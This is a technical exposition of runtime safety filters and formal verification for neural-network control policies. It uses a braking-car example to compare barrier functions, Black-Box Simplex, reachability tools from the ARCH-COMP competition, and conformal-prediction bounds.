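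This gradual correction is the main advantage over switching. Wang and colleagues point out that a filter that switches only at the boundary of the safe set can produce erratic motion when the policy keeps steering the system back towards that boundary. According to Hobbs and colleagues, such chatter can wear out actuators and make the ride unpleasant in a car whose only intervention is maximum braking.

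Finding a suitable b is hard when the brakes have limited strength. Suppose an engineer uses the gap itself, b = d, with γ = 0.1 and ten checks a second. A car that is 40 metres away at 20 m/s covers 2 metres per check, and the inequality allows 4, so the filter lets it continue at the same speed. When the gap has shrunk to 18 metres, the inequality allows only 1.8 metres in the next tenth of a second. Meeting that limit would require braking at 40 m/s², more than six times what the car can do. No permitted command satisfies the inequality, and the car has been unable to stop in time since the gap fell below 33.3 metres.

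Kim and colleagues point out that a geometric constraint, such as keeping a positive distance, does not guarantee that a suitable command exists. The assumption that one exists can also be easy to overlook in a theorem. *Verification and Runtime Assurance for Dynamical Systems with Uncertainty* (Abate, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier filter whose optimisation problem always has a solution if b is a robust control barrier function. However, the paper's definition of such a function lets the command be any real vector, so anyone who applies the result to a machine with limited brakes must check separately that the solution lies within the limits.

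A backup controller can avoid this difficulty. Kim and colleagues review Backup CBF, a method that simulates the backup from the current state and sets b to the smallest safety margin along the simulated path, including the margin by which the path ends inside a known resting region. For the car, this reproduces d − v²/12. Full braking never reduces that quantity, so at least one command within the limits always satisfies the inequality. The filter uses the backup only to define b, then looks for the acceptable command closest to the policy's.

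In continuous time, the inequality limits the rate at which b changes. For many vehicle models this rate depends linearly on the command, so the filter only has to solve a quadratic program, an optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. With disturbances such as wind, the inequality must hold for every possible disturbance, which means infinitely many constraints. Abate and colleagues use bounds on the dynamics to replace these with one linear constraint for each face of a box-shaped or many-sided safe set. They also handle uncertain measurements, where the sensors give a range that contains the true state.

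### Planning an escape at every step

A predictive safety filter computes no large safe set in advance. Each time the policy proposes a command, the filter looks for a complete plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere safe. If it finds none, it looks for the plan whose first command differs least from the proposal. The plan must obey three conditions over a horizon of T steps:

- every predicted state follows from the plant model;
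- every state and command respects the constraints;
- the last state lies in a terminal set, where a simple controller can keep the machine safe for ever.

For the car, the terminal set can be the set of states in which it is stopped in front of the wall. If the policy again proposes a steady speed at 50 metres, the filter finds a plan that slows the car at slightly more than 1 m/s² in the first second and then brakes to a stop. The first command brakes a little harder than the −0.89 m/s² from the margin formula because the plan holds each acceleration for a whole second and cannot stop braking partway through one.

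The filter sends only the first command to the car and plans again at the next check. If the model is exact, the filter always has a plan, because it can reuse the rest of the old one and restore it to full length by adding a command that keeps the car stationary at the end. Control engineers call this property recursive feasibility, and it depends on the terminal set.

The horizon has to be long enough for the car to reach the terminal set. After three seconds of full braking from 20 m/s, the car is still moving at 2 m/s, so a filter with a three-second horizon would find no acceptable plan even on an empty road. The engineer can extend the horizon, which takes more computing during the drive, or enlarge the terminal set, which takes more work beforehand. Hobbs and colleagues describe this as a general trade-off in systems that use a backup.

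The planning problem can also be hard to solve. Schoellig and colleagues note that it is a quadratic program if the dynamics are linear and the constraint sets have flat sides. Nonlinear dynamics make the problem nonconvex, and a solver may then fail to find a plan that exists.

Model predictive shielding avoids the search. It simulates the policy for one interval and then a fixed backup, and passes the policy's command only if the whole path is safe and ends in the resting region. Otherwise it applies the backup. The simulation takes little compute, but the filter rejects a swerve around an obstacle if braking halfway through would fail.

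A newer method called gatekeeper reduces this problem by testing several possible moments for switching to the backup. It might find that braking works after the swerve, even though it fails in the middle. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the policy alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, and possibly in more. But gatekeeper has to simulate the policy over several intervals, so knowing the next command isn't enough. It must be able to run the policy, and it relies on the policy behaving as simulated.

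### Safety from two controllers that nobody trusts

Most filters need a verified backup controller. The Black-Box Simplex Architecture, by Mehmood and colleagues, removes this requirement, so the backup can be as opaque as the policy and can even contain errors. Instead, the trusted monitor stores a sequence of commands that it has already checked.

At each step, the policy proposes one command. The backup controller extends it into a sequence, for example by adding the braking that would follow. The monitor tests whether the sequence is *permanently safe*, meaning that the machine would stay within its constraints under any permitted disturbance while it carries out the sequence and then repeats the last command forever. If the sequence passes, the monitor stores it in place of the old one; otherwise it keeps the old one. The monitor then sends the first command in the stored sequence to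 the machine and removes that command from the sequence.

Suppose the car is 70 metres from the wall at 20 m/s and the policy proposes 0. The backup controller returns the commands 0, −6, −6, −6, −2, 0, each lasting one second. The car would stop after 54 metres and the final 0 would keep it there, so the monitor stores the sequence and sends the first 0.

One second later, the gap is 50 metres and the policy proposes +1 m/s². Even with the best braking afterwards, the car would need more than 57 metres to stop, so the monitor rejects the new sequence. It uses the stored sequence instead (−6, −6, −6, −2, 0 m/s²), which stops the car 16 metres short of the wall. The monitor would do the same if the backup controller had crashed or returned nonsense. If a later proposal passes the test, the policy regains control.

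Under the safety theorem, the machine stays safe regardless of what either controller produces, provided that a permanently safe sequence of commands exists at the start and the monitor accepts only permanently safe sequences. This holds because the monitor only replaces one permanently safe sequence with another, and once the first command of such a sequence has run, the rest is still permanently safe.

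A monitor that rejected everything would satisfy this theorem, so Mehmood and colleagues add a second one about transparency. It guarantees that the policy's command reaches the machine at every step, under three conditions:

- each command that the policy issues leads to a state from which a permanently safe sequence exists;
- the backup controller always finds a permanently safe sequence starting with the policy's command if there is one;
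- the monitor accepts every permanently safe sequence.

The last two conditions are hard to meet. The experiments used a numerical optimiser and a set of neural networks as backup controllers, and neither is guaranteed to find a safe sequence whenever one exists. The safety theorem still applies directly to such a system, but the transparency theorem describes an ideal that a good backup controller approaches.

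In the first experiment, simulated robots evenly spaced around a circle had to cross to the opposite side. Mehmood and colleagues made both controllers unreliable by limiting the number of iterations in their optimisers. In a run with seven robots, the backup controller produced paths that crossed at the eleventh step. The monitor rejected them, and the stored sequence brought the robots to safety. In a harder test with 12 robots, the monitor rejected ten proposals. All the robots reached their targets, and no two came closer than 1.724 units; the required minimum was 1.7.

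The robot experiment also shows that the safety guarantee depends on the monitor's checks being correct. To establish permanent safety, the monitor checked the distances along the planned paths and then checked that the robots' straight-line paths afterwards would never cross. The second check is not quite sufficient, because a fast robot can pass less than 1.7 units behind a slow one without their paths crossing. The theorem does not guarantee safety if the monitor accepts such a case.

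The second experiment simulated groups of F-16 fighters, with 16 state variables for each aircraft. The aircraft started on a circle and flew towards its centre at 807 feet per second (246 m/s), and the policy commanded each to continue straight across. The backup controller used neural networks based on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. These networks handle two aircraft at a time, so Mehmood and colleagues adapted them to larger groups. They compared the networks acting alone with the networks inside Black-Box Simplex, where the monitor required a separation of 1,500 feet (457 m).

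| Aircraft | Closest distance, networks alone | Closest distance, Black-Box Simplex |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 175 ft | 1,602 ft |
| 4 | 5,342 ft | 1,600 ft |
| 15 | collision | 1,500.5 ft |

With three aircraft, the networks alone broke even the 500-foot limit that defines a near mid-air collision. With four, both versions were safe, and the smaller distance under Black-Box Simplex is an advantage because the networks alone sent the aircraft on wide detours, while the monitor let them fly almost straight and intervened only as much as the 1,500-foot rule required. With fifteen, the aircraft ended up circling as if on a roundabout, although nobody had programmed this. Mehmood and colleagues also ran seven aircraft with required separations of 1,500, 1,000 and 500 feet, without having to retrain the networks.

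Half a foot of spare distance is enough in a simulation where the monitor predicts the motion with the same equations that move the aircraft. A monitor for real aircraft would also have to allow for wind, sensor noise and errors in the model. For the robots, Mehmood and colleagues did compute reachable sets that allowed for noise or disturbances. Computing them took about two milliseconds for seven robots. These sets grow with time because the stored commands are fixed in advance and can't correct for a disturbance.

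In both experiments, the monitor controlled every vehicle. A stored sequence contained commands for the whole group, so each aircraft could rely on the others to follow the plan. The results therefore don't show that the method protects an aircraft from one that somebody else is flying.

### Filters for learned policies

A learned policy may propose a mixture of quite different manoeuvres, such as parking on the left or on the right, each with a probability. A filter that follows only the most probable one can get stuck. Jun and Joa (2026), in *Predictive Safety Filter for Multi-Modal Learned Policies*, instead search for a safe path that has a high probability under the whole mixture. Their filter needs the candidate paths and their probabilities, not just the next command.

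They simulated 100 parking attempts, half of them with a wall blocking the manoeuvres that the policy initially preferred. With a two-second horizon, their filter reached a parking space in 99 attempts. A filter that followed only the most probable manoeuvre reached a space in all 50 attempts without the wall. In all 50 attempts with the wall, it brought the car to a safe stop and the car stayed there. Neither filter allowed a collision.

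These results depend on strong assumptions. The filter has an exact model of the car, and the obstacles don't move. The simulated car also reaches any commanded speed, including zero, within a tenth of a second, so it needs almost no distance to stop. The filter has no terminal set, and Jun and Joa acknowledge that it does not guarantee recursive feasibility. A car that needs more distance to stop could therefore reach a state in which the filter has no feasible plan.

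*Sampling-Based Safety Filter with Probabilistic Restrictiveness Guarantee* (Park, Sung and Ahn, 2026) does provide a proof. Its filter predicts the state after the policy's command and samples hundreds of possible continuations. If any of them is safe, the filter passes the command and stores that continuation as the backup; otherwise it follows the backup already stored, much as Black-Box Simplex does. The proof assumes an exact, deterministic model, a successful first check, and sampled sequences that all end in a set where the machine can remain safe. If the backup is braking, the continuations must also last longer than the machine takes to stop.

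Sampling can miss a safe continuation, which reduces performance but not safety. If the filter intervenes after 757 samples, then almost certainly at most 10% of the sequences from the sampling distribution would have been safe, though a safe sequence may still have existed. The sampling distribution also affects performance. Park and colleagues found that a robot got stuck behind obstacles when its filter concentrated samples around one manoeuvre.

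They also tested the filter on a Decision Transformer, a neural network that maps past states directly to accelerations, as it drove vehicles through a junction without traffic lights. They ran 100 test cases each with three, four and five vehicles. Without the filter, the network caused 4, 12 and 15 collisions respectively. The filter prevented all of them, intervening in 8, 21 and 38 cases. With five vehicles, at least 23 of the 38 cases in which it intervened would have ended without a collision anyway. Here too, one system controlled all the vehicles.

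### Being in the path and on time

The machine must carry out exactly the command that the filter inspected, and the filter must finish its calculation before the command is due. A limits-only monitor can avoid both requirements.

The first requirement goes beyond Wan and colleagues' rule that the policy must be unable to bypass the override. If the policy issues a hundred commands a second and the filter checks ten times a second, nine out of ten commands reach the brakes unchecked. The filter must either hold each approved command until the next check, which makes the policy respond more slowly, or go back to allowing for the worst case between checks.

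The second demand delays safe commands as well as dangerous ones, because each has to wait for approval. Jun and Joa report an average of about 80 milliseconds per decision on a desktop computer, for a car that needs a command every 100 milliseconds. At 20 m/s, a car travels 1.6 metres in 80 milliseconds, and the filter's prediction has to account for that distance. In one of their configurations, the average was 127.5 milliseconds, so the decision would usually have arrived too late.

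Larger groups also take more computation to simulate. The F-16 simulation ran about 55 times faster than real time for a single aircraft. If one processor simulated fifteen aircraft in turn, it could predict only about seven seconds ahead in the two seconds between decisions. Longer predictions would need faster code or several processors.

Black-Box Simplex stays safe when a calculation overruns, because the monitor can abandon the calculation and use the stored sequence. Mehmood and colleagues suggest a time limit for each component and separate hardware for the untrusted controllers, so that a controller crash can't also crash the monitor. A slow filter then causes unnecessary interventions rather than accidents, as long as the monitor always runs on schedule.

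An engineer can also save time by using the input limits first. At 20 m/s with a one-second interval, every permitted command is safe when the gap is more than 65.6 metres, so the filter doesn't need to inspect the command. Safety depends on the policy's command only when the gap is between 33.3 and 65.6 metres.

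## The case for verifying the policy itself

A monitor that has only the input limits must treat a policy that always brakes in time like one that might accelerate towards the wall. Suppose the car's policy sets the acceleration to

u = 0.2(d − 10) − 0.7v,

clipped to the range from −6 to +3 m/s². The policy speeds up on an open road and slows down as the gap closes, aiming for a gap of 10 metres. At 50 metres from the wall and 20 m/s, it brakes at 6 m/s². If nothing interferes, the car stops after 6.3 seconds with 6.9 metres to spare. But with one second between checks, the limits-only monitor takes over at any gap below 65.6 metres at this speed. Anyone who has the formula can see that this policy would be braking there, and closed-loop verification makes use of that knowledge.

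### What only a proof about the policy can show

A monitor's guarantee depends on its override. An override such as full braking may cause a collision from behind on a busy motorway, and some machines have no backup that works in every state. To show that the policy is safe without an override, an engineer has to analyse the policy itself, because the input limits alone aren't enough.

A monitor can guarantee that a delivery robot never hits anyone, but a robot that triggers its backup controller at the depot door every morning also meets that guarantee. Only an analysis of the policy can show that the robot will reach its destination.

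Verification can also expose a bad policy before the machine moves. If the car is 33.4 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 m/s, full braking would stop it 7 centimetres short. The example policy brakes fully at first but eases off below about 7 m/s, and the car rolls into the wall. This policy is therefore safe from only some of the recoverable states.

In *Safety Verification of Model Based Reinforcement Learning Controllers*, Gupta and Hwang (2020) describe a way to find the starting states from which a policy is safe. They first compute every state that the machine could reach under the policy from the intended starting states within a fixed time. If this set touches the unsafe region, they work backwards from that region under the same policy and remove the starting states that lead there, which leaves only the safe ones. Their plant model is a neural network trained on data, so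 they add an error term and let it take its worst value in every state. They estimate this error from data held out from training, so the proof is only as reliable as that estimate.

### Bounding the policy's output

Most verification tools repeat the same cycle. They start with a set of states, compute the range of commands the policy could issue anywhere in the set, and advance the plant model under all those commands. This gives the set of states that starts the next cycle.

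Computing the range of commands is the difficult part when the policy is a neural network. A network consists of layers of neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through an activation function. A common one is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

Interval propagation handles one neuron at a time. To find the highest possible weighted sum, it takes the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. The lowest sum comes from the opposite choices. ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so it only has to be applied to the two ends of the range. The resulting ranges become the input ranges for the next layer.

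The example policy works like a single neuron, with weights of 0.2 and −0.7, a constant of −2 and clipping as its activation function. The car is 50 metres from the wall at 20 m/s, and the policy may change its command at any moment during the next second. The range of commands depends on which states the car passes through, which in turn depend on the commands. Verification tools can handle this circular dependence by guessing a set of states and then checking the guess.

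Suppose the gap stays between 30 and 50 metres and the speed between 14 and 20 m/s. The policy's highest acceleration in these ranges is 0.2 × 40 − 0.7 × 14 = −1.8 m/s². Its lowest is 0.2 × 20 − 0.7 × 20 = −10 m/s², which the clipping raises to −6 m/s². The policy's output therefore lies between −6 and −1.8 m/s².

With accelerations in that range, the car's speed after one second is between 14 and 18.2 m/s. The car has travelled at most 19.1 metres, so the gap is at least 30.9 metres. The car stays in the box for the whole second, so the guess was consistent and the acceleration range holds throughout.

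The braking formula with −1.8 in place of the maximum acceleration gives a required gap of 46.7 metres:

33.3 + (1 − 1.8/6) × 19.1 = 46.7.

At 50 metres, the policy may therefore continue. A filter that reads the next command would need only 33.3 metres, because that command is −6 m/s². However, the filter would have to hold the command for the full second, whereas the calculation above covers a policy that keeps adjusting its braking.

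### Why the bounds loosen

The limit of −1.8 m/s² comes from one corner of the box, where the car is 50 metres away and moving at 14 m/s. The car never reaches that state, because by the time it has slowed to 14 m/s the gap is much smaller. The policy actually uses about 0.7 metres of its safety margin during the second, while the calculation allows for 13.4.

The excess carries over into the next step. If the calculation continues for another second without a new measurement, it produces these ranges:

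| Time | Calculated gap | Actual gap | Calculated speed | Actual speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 50 m | 50 m | 20 m/s | 20 m/s |
| 1 s | 30.9–33.0 m | 32.9 m | 14.0–18.2 m/s | 14.2 m/s |
| 2 s | 13.2–22.0 m | 21.2 m | 8.0–17.2 m/s | 9.4 m/s |

After two seconds, the box contains a state in which the car is 13.2 metres from the wall, travelling at 17.2 m/s, and needs 24.7 metres to stop, so the proof fails even though the real car is in no danger. A monitor avoids this problem by measuring the car's state again after one second. The gap is then 32.9 metres and the car needs only 27.9 to stop, so the monitor lets the policy continue. A proof made before the drive can't use new measurements, so it has to control the errors in other ways.

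Shorter steps help. In the first tenth of a second, the gap stays above 48 metres and the speed above 19.4 m/s, and the highest possible acceleration is −5.58 instead of −1.8 m/s². Dividing the starting set into smaller boxes and verifying each separately also helps, but the number of boxes multiplies with every state variable the engineer divides.

Another remedy is to track how the quantities depend on each other. Suppose the gap is 50 metres, the speed is between 18 and 20 m/s, and the car holds each command for one second. The policy's output is between −6 and −4.6 m/s². Adding the two ranges, which ignores any dependence between them, gives a speed between 12 and 15.4 m/s after one second, so the uncertainty grows from 2 to 3.4 m/s.

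We can write the speed as 19 + z, where z is an unknown number between −1 and 1. The command is then −5.3 − 0.7z, and the speed after one second is 13.7 + 0.3z, which lies between 13.4 and 14.0 m/s. The uncertainty shrinks to 0.6 m/s because the formula accounts for a faster car braking harder.

Taylor models extend this idea to curved functions. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) explains the method. A Taylor model is a polynomial in variables like z, together with an interval that bounds the polynomial's error. The method applies a network's weighted sums to the polynomial directly, but it replaces each activation function with a polynomial approximation and adds the approximation error to the interval. These errors accumulate as the network grows.

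### What current tools can prove

The ARCH workshop holds a yearly competition for tools that verify neural network controllers together with the plants they control. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes how four tools performed on 12 problems on the same hardware. Four of the problems show the range of results.

| Problem | Policy network | State variables | Time covered | Result |
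|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car following a car that brakes | 5 layers of 20 neurons | 6 | 5 s | Proof by all four tools in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Unicycle reaching a target | 1 hidden layer of 500 | 4 | 10 s | Proof by three tools in 7 to 11 s |
| Quadrotor reaching and holding a height | 3 hidden layers of 64 | 12 | 5 s | CORA: proof in 33 s; CROWN-Reach: proof in 58 min; JuliaReach: no proof |
| Spacecraft obeying a speed limit while docking | 2 hidden layers of 256 | 4 | 40 s | No proof by CORA or JuliaReach |

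The quadrotor result is the most impressive of these, because grid methods struggle with more than about six state variables. CROWN-Reach had to divide the starting states into 1,024 boxes. JuliaReach found a proof only when the starting ranges were 100 times narrower.

These proofs cover small sets of starting states. In the car problem, the following car starts at 30 to 30.2 m/s, and the car in front has one prescribed braking command. Covering every speed from 0 to 30 m/s in intervals of that width would take 150 runs, even with everything else held fixed.

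The docking problem shows how loose bounds can prevent a tool from proving safety. Simulated spacecraft behaved stably, but the reachable set that CORA computed grew too large to be useful. JuliaReach succeeded only after halving the range of starting speeds. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the curved shape of the speed limit, which depends on the distance to the target. They also suspect that frequent commands loosen the bounds. When balancing a pole on a cart, the policy acts every 0.02 seconds, or 500 times in the ten seconds covered. CORA found a proof for this problem only after shrinking each starting range to 40% of its width.

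Tools can often show that a policy is unsafe much faster than they can prove it safe, because one bad run is enough. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, a survey by Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026), calls the search for such a run falsification and notes that failing to find one does not prove the policy safe. In the competition, three tools took 2 to 7 seconds to find a violation by an aeroplane controller with 12 state variables.

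The verdict can also depend on how the proof models the controller's timing. Three tools proved that a neural network controller swings a pendulum into the required range within half a second and keeps it there for the next half second. The fourth, immrax, assumes that the controller updates its command continuously instead of every 0.05 seconds, and under that assumption the same network failed.

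No network in the competition had more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. JuliaReach became up to about three times faster on some problems between 2025 and 2026, but Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same solved and unsolved cases as the year before.

He and colleagues worked on a robot that steers around obstacles using 20 laser distance readings. They gave the policy's hidden layers only 26 neurons each so that Taylor models could handle it. For each state the robot had passed through, they computed the range of commands the policy might issue if its inputs were off by up to 0.01. They picked nine commands from this range, simulated each for one control interval, and checked that the robot kept its distance from obstacles. This took about 2.5 seconds per state.

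In simulation, 99.1% of the states passed. On a real robot, 99.2% passed, yet about 8% of the 500 runs ended in a collision. Even in the runs with collisions, 91% of the states passed. A robot can pass a test that checks only one interval ahead until shortly before it crashes. He et al. say that they prove only the command ranges and that the collision check does not prove closed-loop safety. Their results are useful for comparing policies, but don't show that a policy will keep the robot safe.

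### No general method for unlimited time

In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann prove that it is undecidable whether a machine controlled by a ReLU network can ever get from a set of starting states to a set of target states, such as crashes. This means that no algorithm can give the correct answer in every case, however fast the computer.

The proof uses a control loop to simulate a two-counter machine. This is a very simple computer whose program can add one to a counter, subtract one, or jump to another line if a counter is zero. No algorithm can determine for every such program whether it will ever stop.

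The machine's state consists of three numbers, the current program line and the two counters. Schilling and Zimmermann build a network that takes these numbers and outputs their values after one program step. For each line of the program, a group of neurons outputs 1 if that line is the current one and 0 otherwise. If the line's instruction is to add one to a counter, the network adds that line's output to the counter. The plant stores the network's output as the new state, so running the control loop runs the program. An algorithm that could always decide whether the loop reaches the "stop" line could also decide whether any given program stops, which no algorithm can do.

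The result holds for networks with just three inputs, three outputs and six hidden layers, even when there is only one starting state. A single hidden layer is enough if the network may have more inputs and outputs.

The theorem is less restrictive in practice than it sounds, because it requires counters that can grow without limit, exact arithmetic and unlimited time, while the competition problems all have a time limit. For plants whose motion follows linear rules, possibly with several modes, Schilling and Zimmermann show that an algorithm can decide whether a crash is possible within any fixed number of steps. Repeating this with more and more steps will eventually find any crash that can happen, but the search may never end if the machine is safe.

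Engineers can still prove that a particular machine is safe forever by finding a set of states that contains no crash and that the machine never leaves once inside. The theorem only rules out a method that would find such a proof for every safe machine. Undecidability also isn't specific to neural networks, because the problem is undecidable for some complicated plants even without a controller. A backup controller for such a plant could raise the same difficulty, although an engineer can choose one simple enough to analyse.

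For networks of practical size, the amount of computation is the more pressing problem. Deciding whether some input in a given set leads to an output in another set is NP-complete, even for one pass through a ReLU network, and all known algorithms for NP-complete problems can take exponential time in the worst case. Tools that compute bounds avoid this exponential worst case, but they sometimes find neither a proof nor a violation.

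### Larger policies and larger state spaces

A critic can fairly say that a thousand neurons is tiny. Manganaris and colleagues describe robot policies moving towards large general-purpose models, and warn that the complexity that makes these policies capable also limits confidence in them.

A common way to prove safety for unlimited time is to find a certificate, such as the barrier functions described earlier, and verify its conditions throughout the state space. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) point out in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* that the computation required grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does for grid methods.

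Henzinger and colleagues propose checking the certificate during operation, and only in the region the machine could enter in the next few moments. If the check fails, a monitor raises a warning early enough for a fail-safe to take over. This avoids most of the checking, since a machine visits only a small part of its state space. But it gives up the main advantages of closed-loop verification, because the machine needs a fail-safe again and nobody knows in advance whether the policy will complete its task.

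A more promising reply is to verify only the part of the software that chooses the commands. The planning software in a car may be huge, while the controller that turns a planned path into steering and braking can be small. A proof about that controller is valuable but doesn't show that the planned path was sensible.

### Policies that see through a camera

The car's policy used the exact gap and speed. A policy that works from camera images needs a different kind of proof, because the plant model predicts the car's position but not the image its camera will record there. Verification would require a model of every image possible in each state, in all weather and lighting. Small details in those images matter too. Sasaki and colleagues cite research in which a barely visible change to an image caused a trained network to misclassify it.

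One reply is to split the policy into a perception part, which estimates the gap and speed from the image, and a control part, which chooses the command. The engineer then verifies the control part for every estimate within a given error of the true values. Suppose the estimates may be off by up to 1 metre and 0.5 m/s, while the monitor has its own accurate sensors. In the example at 50 metres, the policy's highest possible acceleration rises from −1.8 to −1.25 m/s², and the required gap rises from 46.7 to 48.7 metres. This is still less than 50 metres, so the policy may continue.

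The hard part is then establishing the error limit. Nobody can prove that a camera system is never wrong by more than a metre, so the limit has to come from testing, which makes the final guarantee partly statistical. A single network that goes straight from images to commands has no intermediate estimate for the engineer to put such a limit on.

### When the policy changes

A proof about a policy no longer applies once the developer retrains the policy, whereas the limits-only guarantee still holds. For small networks, the developer can run the verification again. The successful proofs in the competition took between a fraction of a second and an hour, which is short compared with the time between software updates. But the tool may fail to find a proof for the new version even if it is safe. The developer then has to delay the update or change the policy. A policy that keeps learning while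 it drives would need a new proof after every change.

An attacker could also replace the policy after it has passed verification. The vehicle can check that the installed file is the verified one, and a monitor could rely on the narrower range of commands while this check succeeds and fall back on the input limits otherwise. The check would not detect faulty hardware that runs the right file incorrectly.

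Secrecy is easier to deal with. If firm B doesn't want to reveal its policy to firm A, it can run the verification itself or have an independent laboratory do it. Firm A then has to trust whoever ran it, unless the tool produces a proof that firm A can check without seeing the weights.

### Training policies that are easy to verify

The main response to the problem of scale is to train networks so that their properties are easier to prove. Even when two networks of the same size behave almost identically, a verification tool can sometimes bound the outputs of one much more tightly than those of the other.

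The competition compared two controllers for a robot that has to avoid an obstacle and reach a target area after six seconds. Both have two hidden layers of 64 neurons. The first learned from individual states in the usual way, while the second learned from whole sets of nearby states so that small changes in the state would have less effect on its commands. CORA took 412 seconds to verify the first controller and 2.3 seconds to verify the second. JuliaReach couldn't verify the first but verified the second in 7.6 seconds.

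Chaudhury, Estornell and Everett (2025) go further in *Learning Verifiable Control Policies Using Relaxed Verification* by running a verification tool during training. In each round, a fast method called CROWN encloses the network and the plant model between linear bounds, and this gives a box around the states that the machine could reach at each step. The training then adjusts the network's weights to reduce a penalty, which grows if

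- the boxes overlap an obstacle;
- their centres are far from the goal;
- they are large;
- they keep moving or changing size late in the run.

The penalty for large boxes makes the policy easier to verify. Chaudhury and colleagues trained a simulated vehicle once with a high weight on this penalty and once with a low weight. The vehicle drove almost identically in both cases, but the calculated boxes were much tighter with the high weight. Loose boxes can touch an obstacle that the vehicle itself would avoid. In another of their experiments, a simpler, linear policy avoided the obstacles in simulated runs, but its boxes touched them, so there was no proof of safety.

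The penalty for late movement can lead to a guarantee that holds for unlimited time. In one experiment, the box at step 23 lay inside the box at step 22. Every state in the earlier box therefore leads to another state in that box, so the vehicle can never leave it. That box was about 5.5 units long and 1 unit wide, whereas the goal was a square with sides of 1 unit. The vehicle is therefore guaranteed to stay near the goal forever, but not to stay inside it.

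Chaudhury and colleagues also trained a policy with hidden layers of 24, 48 and 24 neurons for a simplified quadrotor with six state variables. The calculated boxes stayed clear of both obstacles and reached the goal within 20 steps. The penalties only encourage safe behaviour, so the developer still has to verify the finished policy and may find that it fails.

In these examples, training for verifiability reduced performance only slightly or not at all. But all the networks were small, and the tasks were simple enough for small networks to do well. If a task needs a policy with millions of weights, the developer can't yet expect a closed-loop proof, however the policy was trained.

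## The case for estimating the policy's behaviour from data

An engineer can record what a policy does without reading its code or bounding the output of every layer, so a policy with millions of weights is as easy to observe as one with a thousand. If the recordings show mostly gentle acceleration, they can support a tighter assumption than full throttle at every check, as long as the policy keeps behaving as it did when recorded.

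### Extending the current trend

The simplest predictive monitors use only the last few measurements of the current drive. *Predictive Monitoring of Black-Box Dynamical Systems* (Henzinger, Kresse and colleagues, 2024) fits a polynomial to these measurements and extends it into the future. The method needs neither the plant model nor the policy.

Suppose the monitor measures gaps of 54.12, 52.03 and 50 metres, a tenth of a second apart. The car covered 2.09 metres in the first interval and 2.03 in the second. Its average speed therefore fell from 20.9 to 20.3 m/s, so it is braking at 6 m/s². If this trend continues, the predicted gap after t seconds is 50 − 20.3t + 3t², which has a minimum of about 15.7 metres. The true minimum is 16.7 metres if the car keeps braking. A monitor that assumed constant speed would predict a crash in about 2.5 seconds. This simpler prediction, called time to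 collision, is a standard measure in automated driving.

Henzinger and colleagues compared the two methods on simulated racing cars with 70 controllers. Some followed a planned path, while others steered towards the widest gap. A state counted as unsafe if the car was within half a metre of the track's edge.

| Controllers | Seconds ahead | Violations predicted: polynomial | Violations predicted: time to collision | False warnings: polynomial | False warnings: time to collision |
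|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path-following | 0.5 | 99.9% | 95.4% | 1.4% | 4.2% |
| Path-following | 1.0 | 99.1% | 87.0% | 9.9% | 23.6% |
| Gap-seeking | 0.5 | 99.3% | 80.8% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Gap-seeking | 1.0 | 99.7% | 91.1% | 26.2% | 19.8% |

The false-warning columns show how often the monitor warned at steps where no violation was coming. The polynomial method missed very few violations, but it gave many more false warnings when it looked a full second ahead, especially for the gap-seeking controllers, whose paths were less smooth.

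One second is also shorter than the 3.3 seconds a car needs to stop from 20 m/s. The monitor therefore has to predict whether the car will leave the recoverable set, rather than whether it will crash, and defining that set again requires a plant model.

Henzinger and colleagues prove a bound on the prediction error, but it requires smooth motion and known limits on the derivatives. For the quadratic above, the engineer would need a limit on how fast the acceleration can change. A policy that can jump from full braking to full throttle has no useful such limit, and the three measured gaps don't rule out such a jump.

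### A bound from 99 recorded runs

Conformal prediction, which Feng and colleagues used to bound the error of a neural network, can also turn a set of past runs into a bound on the next one. It works with any policy and assumes nothing about how the policy's behaviour is distributed. It mainly requires the past runs and the new run to be independent draws from the same source.

Suppose an engineer records 99 separate drives in which the car approaches an obstacle at 20 m/s. For each drive, the engineer notes the highest acceleration during the next second. The 95th smallest of the 99 values is 1 m/s². In a new drive of the same kind, there is at least a 95% probability that the highest acceleration will be no more than 1 m/s².

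The proof only involves counting. If the new value comes from the same source as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any rank among the hundred. It stays within the bound if it is among the 95 smallest, which has a 95% chance of happening.

With K runs and an accepted failure probability ε, the bound is the value with rank (K + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, note that this requires at least (1 − ε)/ε runs. A 95% bound therefore needs 19 runs and a 99.9% bound needs 999. With fewer runs, the method gives no bound, and the monitor has to use the input limits instead.

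Using the 1 m/s² from the recordings in the braking formula, instead of the limit of 3 m/s², reduces the gap needed at 20 m/s and δ = 1 second from 65.6 to 57.3 metres. The policy can therefore stay in control for another 8.3 metres.

However, the 95% applies to each draw, so if the monitor makes 3,600 checks in an hour, the policy can be expected to exceed the bound about 180 times. At this speed, an exceedance can cause a crash only if the gap is between 57.3 and 65.6 metres, where the monitor has relied on the lower figure. In the worst case, the policy opens the throttle fully at 57.3 metres. One second later the backup takes over, but the car still hits the wall at about 10 m/s.

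A stricter bound needs far more data. To expect only one exceedance in a thousand hours, the engineer would need a failure probability of 1 in 3.6 million, which takes almost 3.6 million independent runs. If the policy used full throttle even once in the minimum number of runs, the bound would be 3 m/s² again, and the data would not have tightened it.

### What the 95% averages over

The 95% is an average over all the sets of 99 runs that the engineer might have recorded, and the recorded set may contain unusually few extreme runs. *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (2026) gives the distribution of the true probability that the bound holds for a fixed set. In this example, the distribution is Beta(95, 5), with a mean of 95%, but about 44% of sets give a bound that holds less than 95% of the time, and one in 40 gives a bound that holds less than 90% of the time.

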